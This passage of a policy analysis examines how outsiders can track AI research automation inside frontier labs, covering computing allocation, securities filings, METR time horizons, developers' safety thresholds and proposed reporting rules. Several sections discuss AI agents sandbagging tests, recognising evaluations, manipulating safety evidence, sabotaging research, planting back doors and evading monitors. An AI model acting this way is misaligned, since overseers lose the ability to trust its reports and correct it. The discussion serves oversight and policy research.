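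The division of computing would be the most useful of these if outsiders could see it properly. Chan and colleagues would check whether internal inference, in which the company's own staff and agents run finished models, grows faster than inference for customers. If it does, automation is a likely reason. If both grow at the same rate, the company may just be growing. But they describe the public estimates, including Josh You's from 2025, as calculations from dollars spent, which don't show in detail what the computing was for. The companies have also become more secretive. In 2024, many stopped disclosing how much computing they use for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

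A developer's business partners sometimes disclose more than the developer does. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, notes that a SpaceX filing revealed a contract under which Anthropic reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing. That spending, $15 billion a year, is a strong clue to how much computing Anthropic has, but it doesn't show whether agents, training runs or customers use it.

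Outsiders could try to fill this gap by comparing a developer's revenue with its computing bill. From the revenue and the developer's usual profit margin, they could estimate what it spends on serving customers, subtract that from the total computing bill, and attribute the rest to research. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. You works at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry.

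An invented example shows how imprecise this is. Suppose a developer spends $40 billion a year on computing and earns $60 billion. If serving customers costs 40% of revenue, or $24 billion, $16 billion is left for research. If it costs 60%, only $4 billion is left. A reasonable disagreement about the margin can therefore change the research figure fourfold, and that figure still combines agents with training runs and experiments. If internal agents cost $1 billion and their use doubled, outsiders could not detect the change from these figures.

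The real revenue figures also introduce errors. You and Bye point out that when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue while OpenAI counts only its share. They also warn that the dates and amounts in press reports are too uncertain to take the growth calculations literally.

Chan and colleagues suggest a simpler ratio, the percentage of research spending that goes to computing, which should rise as agents replace people's work. Companies could calculate it from their accounts. It would also rise with a bigger training run, more expensive chips or waste.

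LinkedIn profiles show roughly how many researchers a company has, but changes in that number are hard to interpret. A fall might mean that agents are taking over. But Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because each person gets more done, so the number of researchers could stay high or rise until agents can do everything. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues report that junior roles make up a smaller share of technical hiring, and that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Outsiders could have noticed the change in hiring from job adverts, but only the company could compare it with the hours its agents worked.

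Outsiders learn most about how agents work from published research. For its project on weak supervisors, for example, Anthropic describes how each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and how staff kept the important logs elsewhere so that an agent couldn't delete them by accident. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) makes the best case for what a careful reader can do with such material. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that "all the publicly available information" pointed to a probability of at least 60% that AI R&D with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028. If public sources support a conclusion that drastic, they must be of some use. But Clark, as an insider, knows which public claims to believe, and a government can't learn from a forecast for 2028 what is happening this month.

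Developers also publish what suits them. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in OpenAI's 81-page safety report. Anthropic doesn't seem to regard the traces as sufficient either. It introduced its September 2026 page, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with the sentence "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." One of the three measurements on the page is how Anthropic allocates its computing.

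### Anthropic's securities filing

Investors can sue over false statements in a securities filing, which gives it a clear advantage over a blog post. Anthropic's filing, made public in October 2026, contains the most direct evidence of internal use in any securities filing so far. According to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, the figure in the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

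Anthropic had put Claude's share at more than 80% in May, and The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, reports from the same account that engineers in the second quarter were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The share went from over 80% to over 90% while the volume apparently rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, so someone tracking only the share would have seen a modest change.

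"Over 90%" probably understates Claude's share of Anthropic's code considerably. In 2024 people wrote nearly all of that code. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of an output 45 times as large, the average engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe. If engineers wrote only as much as they did then, Claude's share would be about 98%. Either the true share is well above 90% or the two figures measure different things, and an outsider can't tell which. More code also doesn't mean proportionately more progress, and these figures don't cover the experiments agents run or how much freedom they have.

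Outsiders also could not read the filing until nearly five months after Anthropic (2026) announced, on 1 June, that it had submitted a draft confidentially. The first public version lacked full third-quarter results. Mowshowitz rejects the suspicion that Anthropic was hiding them, because the company had only 26 days to prepare them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, carries the standard notice that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

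Comparing developers through such documents is even harder. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in early 2026 that AI generated 50% of new code at Google, which may not measure the same thing as Anthropic's share of "contributions". Securities law requires neither number, so both companies can drop theirs from the next report or count it differently.

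## The case for capability tests instead of adoption figures

A developer can test a model before any of its staff rely on it, and so before any adoption measure could detect it. The tests can show whether the model can write training software or break into other computers. Advocates of capability tests would act on those results. If a model can do most of a research engineer's job, they see no reason to wait until engineers have handed the job over.

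METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave an early statement of this view in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). At the time, developers' safety policies and most outside evaluators concentrated on testing models before public release. METR thought this made sense for products that mainly endanger their buyers. A powerful model, however, can endanger people who never use it while its developer is still keeping it secret. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, and agents pursuing unintended goals could sabotage research inside the company. METR therefore recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum, and try to forecast a model's abilities before training it.

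METR's objection to testing only at release applies even more strongly to adoption figures, because adoption begins after release, though METR did not weigh those figures as a warning sign. METR also didn't think tests were enough. It wanted developers to put more emphasis on better security against theft, monitoring of agents inside the company and more disclosure than on additional pre-release tests. Security matters in particular because thieves can still take a model after the company stops using it.

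### How a test becomes a trigger

No one has to act on a test result unless the response was set in advance. Developers set responses in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards for each. The company describes a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. It picks tests that should reveal the ability, runs them on new models and uses the results to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the framework calls for the safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned).

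Errors can enter at each step. A test shows only what the testers manage to get out of the model, and in 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety buffer, so that a test would trigger well before a model reached the dangerous level. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the policy's published history that it could not predict such buffers with confidence and relied on rough estimates.

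The obligation has also weakened. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026 the company has separated its own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is coherent, but a trigger is meant to settle the response beforehand, and this one leaves the most demanding responses undecided.

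### Thresholds for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI R&D. The company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of 5, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

Anthropic gives an example of what it means to double the pace of progress. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient each year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings about that much. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, because twice as much research doesn't always bring twice as much progress.

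OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement, "high" and "critical". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 separates accelerating AI research from fully automating it. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic's went through four versions between February and May 2026), so the table gives the date of each.

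| Developer | What reaches the threshold | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, or AI progress runs at double the expected pace, plausibly because of automation | Whenever Anthropic judges that it has reached the threshold, whether or not a model is on sale |
| OpenAI "high", April 2025 | The model has the same effect as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Safeguards before deployment; the tests also cover major agents that OpenAI uses only internally |
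| OpenAI "critical", April 2025 | An agent surpasses human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development, so before internal use |
| Google DeepMind acceleration, September 2025 | Use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Review before release and before large-scale internal use |
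| Google DeepMind automation, September 2025 | The model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Review before release and before large-scale internal use |

Several of these conditions describe effects that only internal use can produce. Before anyone uses a model, testers can check whether it could do a research team's work, but no one can check whether it has doubled the pace of research until researchers have worked with it for months. For those conditions, the tests lose their main advantage over adoption measures, which is that they can be run before a model is used.

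Anthropic's threshold also doesn't interrupt internal use. The plans the company attaches to it include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work and regular assessments of Claude's behavior. They don't include a pause, although Anthropic says it remains free to pause if it sees fit.

Anthropic faced this difficulty publicly in the autumn of 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, which had seen a private version of the company's August report, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought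 it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. AP (2026) reported the same day that an independent analysis found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

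Anthropic's rule covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes, which could reassure someone who favours tests. As Zinner points out, by the time benchmark results establish a faster trend, the research behind those models is over. But an expectation is a forecast, and a test of any one model on 9 November would have given a different answer from the one the company gave on 10 November. The company's records and forecasts, rather than a model's test results, triggered the threshold that matters most here.

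### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known capability test is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* both explain the calculation.

1. METR collects tasks of widely varying difficulty, mostly in software and AI research. The original set had 170.
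2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Where nobody has succeeded, it estimates the length.
3. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and records whether it succeeds.
4. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance.

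If h is the horizon and β is a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

METR (2026) turns this around to find the length of task that a model completes with any chosen probability p:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

A model's 50% horizon is h, and its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which depends heavily on β. For example, using invented values of β, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of 6.75 hours if β is 1 and about 1.7 hours if β is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ fourfold in the length of tasks they complete 80% of the time.

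A 27-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person 27 hours. The model usually finishes them much faster than a person would. METR (2026) lists the belief that the model can work alone for 27 hours among the common misreadings of its measure.

METR's latest results, published on 20 November, show time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

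At that pace, horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks, the time Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement, and more than triple in six months. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its regular evaluations from three months to six, because a deadline had encouraged rushed work. A developer that tests on a fixed six-month schedule could now miss most of a large change between tests.

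In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's time horizons, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that factor equals a little over four months of growth, so a government trigger set at a particular horizon could go off about four months early or late.

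Time-horizon measurements are weakest for long tasks. When METR expanded its collection in January 2026, it had 31 long tasks, only five of which had actual human completion times (METR, 2026). Equal ratios on the time scale also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, after which difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A sensible use of the measure would rely on the trend and treat any single horizon as approximate.

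Capability tests also have a timing problem that better statistics won't fix. METR's regular results cover public models, and because METR has limited capacity, they can appear some time after a release or not at all. Results from the field's best-known capability test therefore usually arrive after developers have begun using a model internally, as do the adoption figures they might replace. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an exception, but they depend on Anthropic giving METR access.

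### Government tests before release

The US government has tested some models earlier than that. Since 2024, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has had access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before their release. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. A government body can therefore test models before release, but the center's access came from agreements with the companies, and Congress had not yet written the center into law.

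In August the White House and the main developers agreed on another voluntary arrangement, which officials declined to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described its contents based on reports and people who knew about the discussions. A developer can give a model to the government for up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly want the model as close to launch-ready as possible, not an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). The arrangement covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined those terms.

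This is a poor trigger for outsiders because the presidential order behind the arrangement allows the government to classify how it decides that a model is covered. Outsiders therefore can't know which result would oblige whom to do what. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) had already reported in July that technology companies and policy groups were worried about the secrecy, and that civilian and intelligence agencies didn't seem to be coordinating.

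Even a published and compulsory version would leave much internal use untested. If it had been in force for Claude Mythos Preview, a full 30-day review before the announcement on 7 April would have started on 8 March, after 12 days of internal use. The government would also have examined a version of the model close to launch, which might have differed from the one staff first used. A model that its developer never intends to release would not be reviewed at all.

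Nolan, citing Axios, reports that the developer's employees would have limited access to the model during the review. That could restrain internal use for a month, but it also gives the developer a reason to finish its most valuable internal work before submitting the model.

METR recommends testing before widespread internal use, which avoids the problem. One test would not be enough, because developers keep retraining the systems their staff use, and someone would have to decide how much change requires a new test. OpenAI's "critical" level and Google DeepMind's review of large-scale internal use show that companies accept the principle. But they run those tests themselves, and a government that waited for release would see only the last test in the series.

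### Saturated tests and models that recognise them

A test saturates when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. Chan and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations by early 2026. The security blog rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company's best task-based tests of AI R&D had also saturated by August.

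Saturation is the biggest problem for a developer that wants to use tests to rule danger out. A model that fails a fairly easy test of research engineering clearly can't replace research engineers, but once a model passes, the test no longer settles the question and the company has to rely on judgement. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that ruling out its AI R&D threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments more subjective than it would like. METR reviewed that month's report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

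Advocates of tests have two good answers to the problem of saturation. Testers can write harder tests, as METR did for its November results. Companies can also agree to treat a saturated test as a positive one. Anthropic did something like this when it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, instead of relying only on its judgement that the models fell short of the threshold. Such a rule errs towards triggering too early, which is safer than triggering too late. But every new model then triggers it, so the result no longer helps distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

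Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. This again sets off a trigger early, so it worries people who want accurate measurement more than people who want a warning.

Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, which would bias results in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues raise this objection about tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sabotage, which could therefore understate the problem. Tests of ability are less exposed. A model can look trustworthy by behaving well while someone is watching, but to look weak it would have to fail tasks on purpose. It would also have to underperform in its everyday work, because a model that failed programming tests while writing most of a company's code would soon attract attention. However, staff can make that comparison only after they have started using the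 model, and the appeal of a capability test is that it comes earlier.

Anthropic warns in its policy that when models reach its AI R&D threshold, they may be carrying out much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments. It therefore recommends that analysts then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. If that is a real possibility, a test gives stronger evidence before staff rely on a model than afterwards, when earlier models may have helped write the test and grade the answers.

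### Test scores and real work

A model can also do well on tests but be less useful at work than its scores suggest. Chan and colleagues explain that real research has vague goals, lasts longer than most tests and involves coordination between projects, and that most benchmarks cover software engineering rather than, say, choosing which idea to pursue. They think rising scores show that AI R&D automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

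According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report, METR's November work included asking models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because developers can train a model on millions of automatically marked attempts, they have improved models fastest on tasks a computer can check, which are also the easiest tasks to put in a test.

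Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the gap between benchmark and internal time horizons. For matched models at 80% success, he estimates that benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

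The gap is probably smaller than Naam's largest ratio implies. He calculated his benchmark horizons by converting scores on another index into METR's units, and 26.7 hours at 80% success is more than METR has measured. METR's 27 hours is for 50% success, so the 80% horizon must be shorter. On the two invented curves above, it would be between 1.7 and 6.75 hours, or roughly 8 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That is still a large difference, and it fits the view that tests overstate what models can do.

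METR's study of experienced open-source programmers measured AI's effect on actual work. The programmers volunteered tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI than without, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Models already had a time horizon of about an hour, so anyone relying on test scores would have expected a considerable benefit.

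METR began a second round in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first study, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

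METR doesn't trust these figures. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted withholding some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People running several agents at once found it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The study therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the true gain is likely larger than its estimates.

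The first result matters to the debate about warnings because it shows that AI tools can become capable well before they bring much benefit. The second round shows that heavy use can make the benefit hard to measure, because a fair comparison needs people willing to work without the tool. An AI developer running this experiment on its own researchers would probably face the same difficulty, which is one reason proposals for tracking internal use rely on records rather than experiments.

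Advocates of capability tests can reply that a test can give a useful warning without measuring productivity. If test scores run ahead of real work, a government acting on them will act too soon, and it can relax a precaution more easily than it can undo a theft or an act of sabotage. This is a fair answer when the only error is timing, but it doesn't address risks that come from how people use a model that never reaches the threshold.

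### Combining capability with internal use

A test's accuracy depends on whether a model is above the capability threshold and on how heavily its developer uses the model.

| | Little internal use | Heavy internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Model above the threshold | The test gives a warning. It overstates the danger from agents at work but not the danger of theft | The test gives a correct warning |
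| Model below the threshold | The test gives no warning, correctly | The test gives no warning and misses the danger |

The top left case covers a developer that has built a powerful model and locked it away, as OpenAI roughly did when it confined Astra in August 2026. Astra's abilities were the same before and after, so a capability test would have given the same result. Someone relying on the test alone would not have known that the company had reduced the risk by cutting back its use of the model. The warning would still have been of some use, because anyone who stole the model would have got all of its abilities.

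In the bottom right case, a miss is worse for an early warning system. Thousands of moderately capable agents with access to training code or permission to merge their own changes can cause damage that no single agent's score would suggest. They can also speed up research without being able to do all of it. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 is not close to replacing its research staff, yet the company decided in the same week that it had met its AI R&D threshold, based on its overall pace.

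Anthropic's policy already has a threshold that depends on both capability and usage. It covers opportunities for sabotage and is listed under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". An AI system meets it if staff rely on the system heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has only a moderate capacity for acting on its own and deceiving people. Anthropic expects the first systems to meet it to be those used extensively inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Testers can check the moderate capacity in advance, but how heavily staff rely on the system and what it can access depend on the company, so testing the model won't reveal them.

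## The case for compulsory reports on internal use

Only an AI developer has records of which agents its staff run, what files and machines those agents can reach, and which of their changes a person reads. Advocates of compulsory reports conclude that governments and the public will learn how a developer uses its agents only if the law makes the developer tell them.

Voluntary reporting lets companies choose what to disclose. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong test scores for marketing and recruiting, and warn that they may omit weak ones. A company that publishes a count of its agents' sabotage attempts also looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's agents have made more. A legal duty to report removes this disadvantage because it applies to every developer. It also avoids the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because the developer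 has to report first.

Companies may also have less and less reason to show outsiders their best systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes the interviews behind the forecasts of internal-only models mentioned earlier. Of the 25 researchers, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. In 12 interviews the reason was competitive advantage, and in 10 it was limited computing, since chips that serve customers can't also run research. One participant thought that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. A company that found this to be true would gain more from using the model than from selling it, and outsiders would then learn nothing about the model from the market.

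### How much compulsion the advocates want

Supporters of these reports differ over how strongly companies should be compelled to make them. Stix and colleagues address companies, not legislators. They suggest that each company set up an oversight board, which would pass selected information to government agencies. That information would include test results, safeguards, emergency plans, the rules on who may use an internal model, and a system card (a document on the model's abilities and risks) written before staff start using it. They think companies might agree in exchange for things only governments can offer, such as power supplies, faster permits and protection for data centres. A company that didn't want this help could choose not to report.

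Kwon and Casper set out the options without choosing among them, but they argue that reporting rules need credible penalties. The penalties they list include fines scaled to revenue, a ban on selling products until the company's internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe internal systems. Someone also has to notice a violation before it can be penalized, and Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only people able to do so.

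Laws in California and New York already require some reporting on internal use but leave companies a lot of discretion over what to include. Papers by Charnock et al. and Delaney et al. each propose what the reports should contain.

OpenAI asks for compulsory rules more openly than any other developer. In its September account, it called for compulsory public tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Three days later, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national rules, including incident reports and shared measures of that progress. The rules would cover only the few well-funded companies that build the most capable systems. OpenAI has an interest in such rules, because openness puts it at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to be equally open. The proposal could still be a good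 one, but OpenAI's interest makes the choice of measures important, and Lehane doesn't specify them.

OpenAI's demand for public tracking also goes further than the advice of Chan and colleagues, who think governments should collect some of the most revealing figures confidentially.

### Which figures governments would collect

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI R&D automation and its effects, and a developer would have to supply most of them. Five come from experiments: scores on tests of research skills; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; trials of whether the company's oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour; and the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given score. Two come from staff surveys about how much AI speeds up their work and shapes major decisions.

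Three more come from daily operations: how researchers divide their time, how many defects turn up in AI's work under different levels of review, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The other four, which describe the organisation, are the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, how computing is divided, the share of research spending that goes to computing, and a list of the actions AI may take with and without human approval.

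The paper suggests that governments set up systems to collect four of these confidentially, possibly only as totals for the whole industry. The ratings in the table come from the paper.

| Metric | What the developer would record | How feasible | How sensitive | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions to launch a training run, divide computing between teams or release a model | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate AI's part |
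| Subversion incidents | Each attempt by an AI to sabotage experiments, plant back doors or manipulate test results | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | It misses attempts that nobody notices |
| Distribution of computing | Computing spent on training, evaluation, experiments, internal agents and customers | Moderate to high | High | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Capital share | Computing as a percentage of all AI R&D spending | High | Moderate | It can rise without any automation |

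The survey of major decisions would give a government information that user counts and capability tests don't. Two companies could have the same number of agents and the same test scores, even if one has AI draft memos and the other approves whatever AI recommends. A company could add the survey to its existing approval process for large training runs. Staff would state whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged, and how crucial its part was.

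Subversion incidents are harder to interpret. An agent that deletes a log might be hiding something or might have misunderstood an instruction, so Chan and colleagues want each record to include an assessment of whether the act looked goal-directed. A company that monitors its agents closely will also find more incidents, so officials couldn't tell whether a rising count meant that the agents were behaving worse or that the monitoring had improved without knowing how much of the agents' work the company had watched.

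The capital share is the easiest measure to calculate and to misread. Suppose a developer spends $80 million on computing for research and $20 million on researchers, a capital share of 80%. If agents let it halve its payroll, the share rises to about 89% (80 out of 90). If it instead keeps all its researchers and doubles its computing for a bigger training run, the share also rises to about 89% (160 out of 180). Chan and colleagues suggest reading the figure alongside the distribution of computing, which helps to separate spending on running models from spending on training them.

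The distribution of computing is probably the most useful of the four for replacing adoption figures, because it measures how much work agents do inside the company. It would have shown the 50-fold rise among staff in the earlier worked example, whether they used a released or an unreleased model.

All four describe automation that has already happened, and the paper warns that there may be much less time to respond by the time they show a worrying trend. They could still be quicker than adoption figures, because a quarterly report would be at most about three months old, while business customers were roughly half a year or more behind OpenAI's staff.

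### What else a report would contain

Numbers alone wouldn't show what the agents are allowed to do or what happens when one misbehaves. Charnock and colleagues sort the information developers should disclose into four categories, each with its own questions. The table lists some of their questions alongside their examples of voluntary disclosure and OpenAI's September account, one of the fullest any developer has published.

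| Category | Sample questions | What developers have published | Missing from OpenAI's September account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? What share of internal use goes to them? | Test scores at release and, for Claude Mythos Preview, while the model was still unreleased | Any comparison of internal and public models |
| Usage | How long do models work without human steering? What share of changes to the training software does an expert review? | General descriptions, such as OpenAI's statement that Codex helped to debug its own training | The share of changes that an expert reviews |
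| Safety mitigations | What monitoring is in place? Has the company tried to make a model fool its own monitors? | OpenAI's description of how it monitors coding agents | Results of attempts to defeat the monitoring |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? How many employees have access, and how senior are they? | OpenAI's policy on raising concerns; Anthropic's 24-hour test period before wide internal use of Mythos Preview | Forbidden uses and the number of people with access |

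Developers' voluntary reports are strongest on usage. OpenAI's account breaks down its agents' work by type and gives their running time, success rate and how often people had to step in. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic has published similar figures, including on AI's role in its development work and on staff's ability to oversee and interrupt agents. But none of these metrics shows whether staff understand what the agents produce. The intervention rate comes closest, but it is ambiguous because a researcher can tell an agent to try again after a failed test without reading any of its code.

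The companies' voluntary reports only partly cover the four metrics for governments. Anthropic publishes how it allocates its computing, while OpenAI's account covers only the computing used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI says only in general terms that people still make high-stakes decisions. It reports that agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, but its account doesn't include a running count of such incidents or a capital share. Lehane says the company is developing a framework for reporting serious incidents.

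For companies that find the full list too much, Charnock and colleagues pick out four disclosures that they think offer a lot for little effort: the worrying behaviours the company monitors and its planned responses, the differences in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the training software that an expert reviews. Only the last is a number. They also considered asking how many internal deployments are active at once, how long each has lasted and how long their tasks are, but gave those questions lower priority. A company could therefore answer the whole list without revealing how much work its agents do, which adoption figures also miss. To find this out, a government would have to ask for the computing figures as well.

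Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want the developer's risk report to be built around a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that using the system internally is acceptably safe. The report covers two dangers, that an AI will take harmful actions on its own initiative and that an employee will misuse, alter or steal a model. For each, the developer examines whether the means, motive and opportunity exist.

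Evidence about a misbehaving AI's means includes the fraction of programming tasks in the company's own code that the model can solve, and whether it can hide its reasoning. Evidence about its motive includes "honeypot" tests, in which the model appears to have an unwatched chance to act against the company. The report would describe the model's opportunity by stating what it can change without human review and what fraction of known bad behaviour the monitors catch. For employees, the report would include background checks and the number of people with access to versions of the model with reduced safety filters.

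The paper expects that arguments based on a lack of means will weaken as models improve. Motive should matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour. Developers should present the strongest counterarguments to their conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out, since outsiders otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

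A system is in scope if it is riskier than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If such a system undermines the previous safety case, the developer has 14 days to file a new one. Otherwise the developer reports every quarter, and can mostly reuse its last report if little has changed.

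This is a sensible way to save effort, but the conditions don't include the amount of use, so staff could run 50 times as many agents on a model that customers also have without bringing it into scope. Charnock and colleagues partly close this gap by asking developers to report any new use on privileged tasks, even when they think the existing safety case covers it. An increase in existing uses would still go unreported until the quarterly filing, and might not appear there.

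### Secrets, rivals, attackers and cost

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A change in how a developer divides its computing could reveal a new training run to competitors long before release, and a description of where models help in training could give away a method. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the details only to regulators and trusted outside experts. Developers could also tell regulators some things at once and the public a little later, such as which family of models an internal system belongs to. They could report computing as a normalised figure, which would show the trend without revealing how many chips the company has.

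Summaries work better for some items than for others. Reporting only that staff use models "for coding and research" protects every secret, but that would have been equally true in 2025 and 2026, so nobody could tell from it that anything had changed. Reporting a normalised trend loses much less information.

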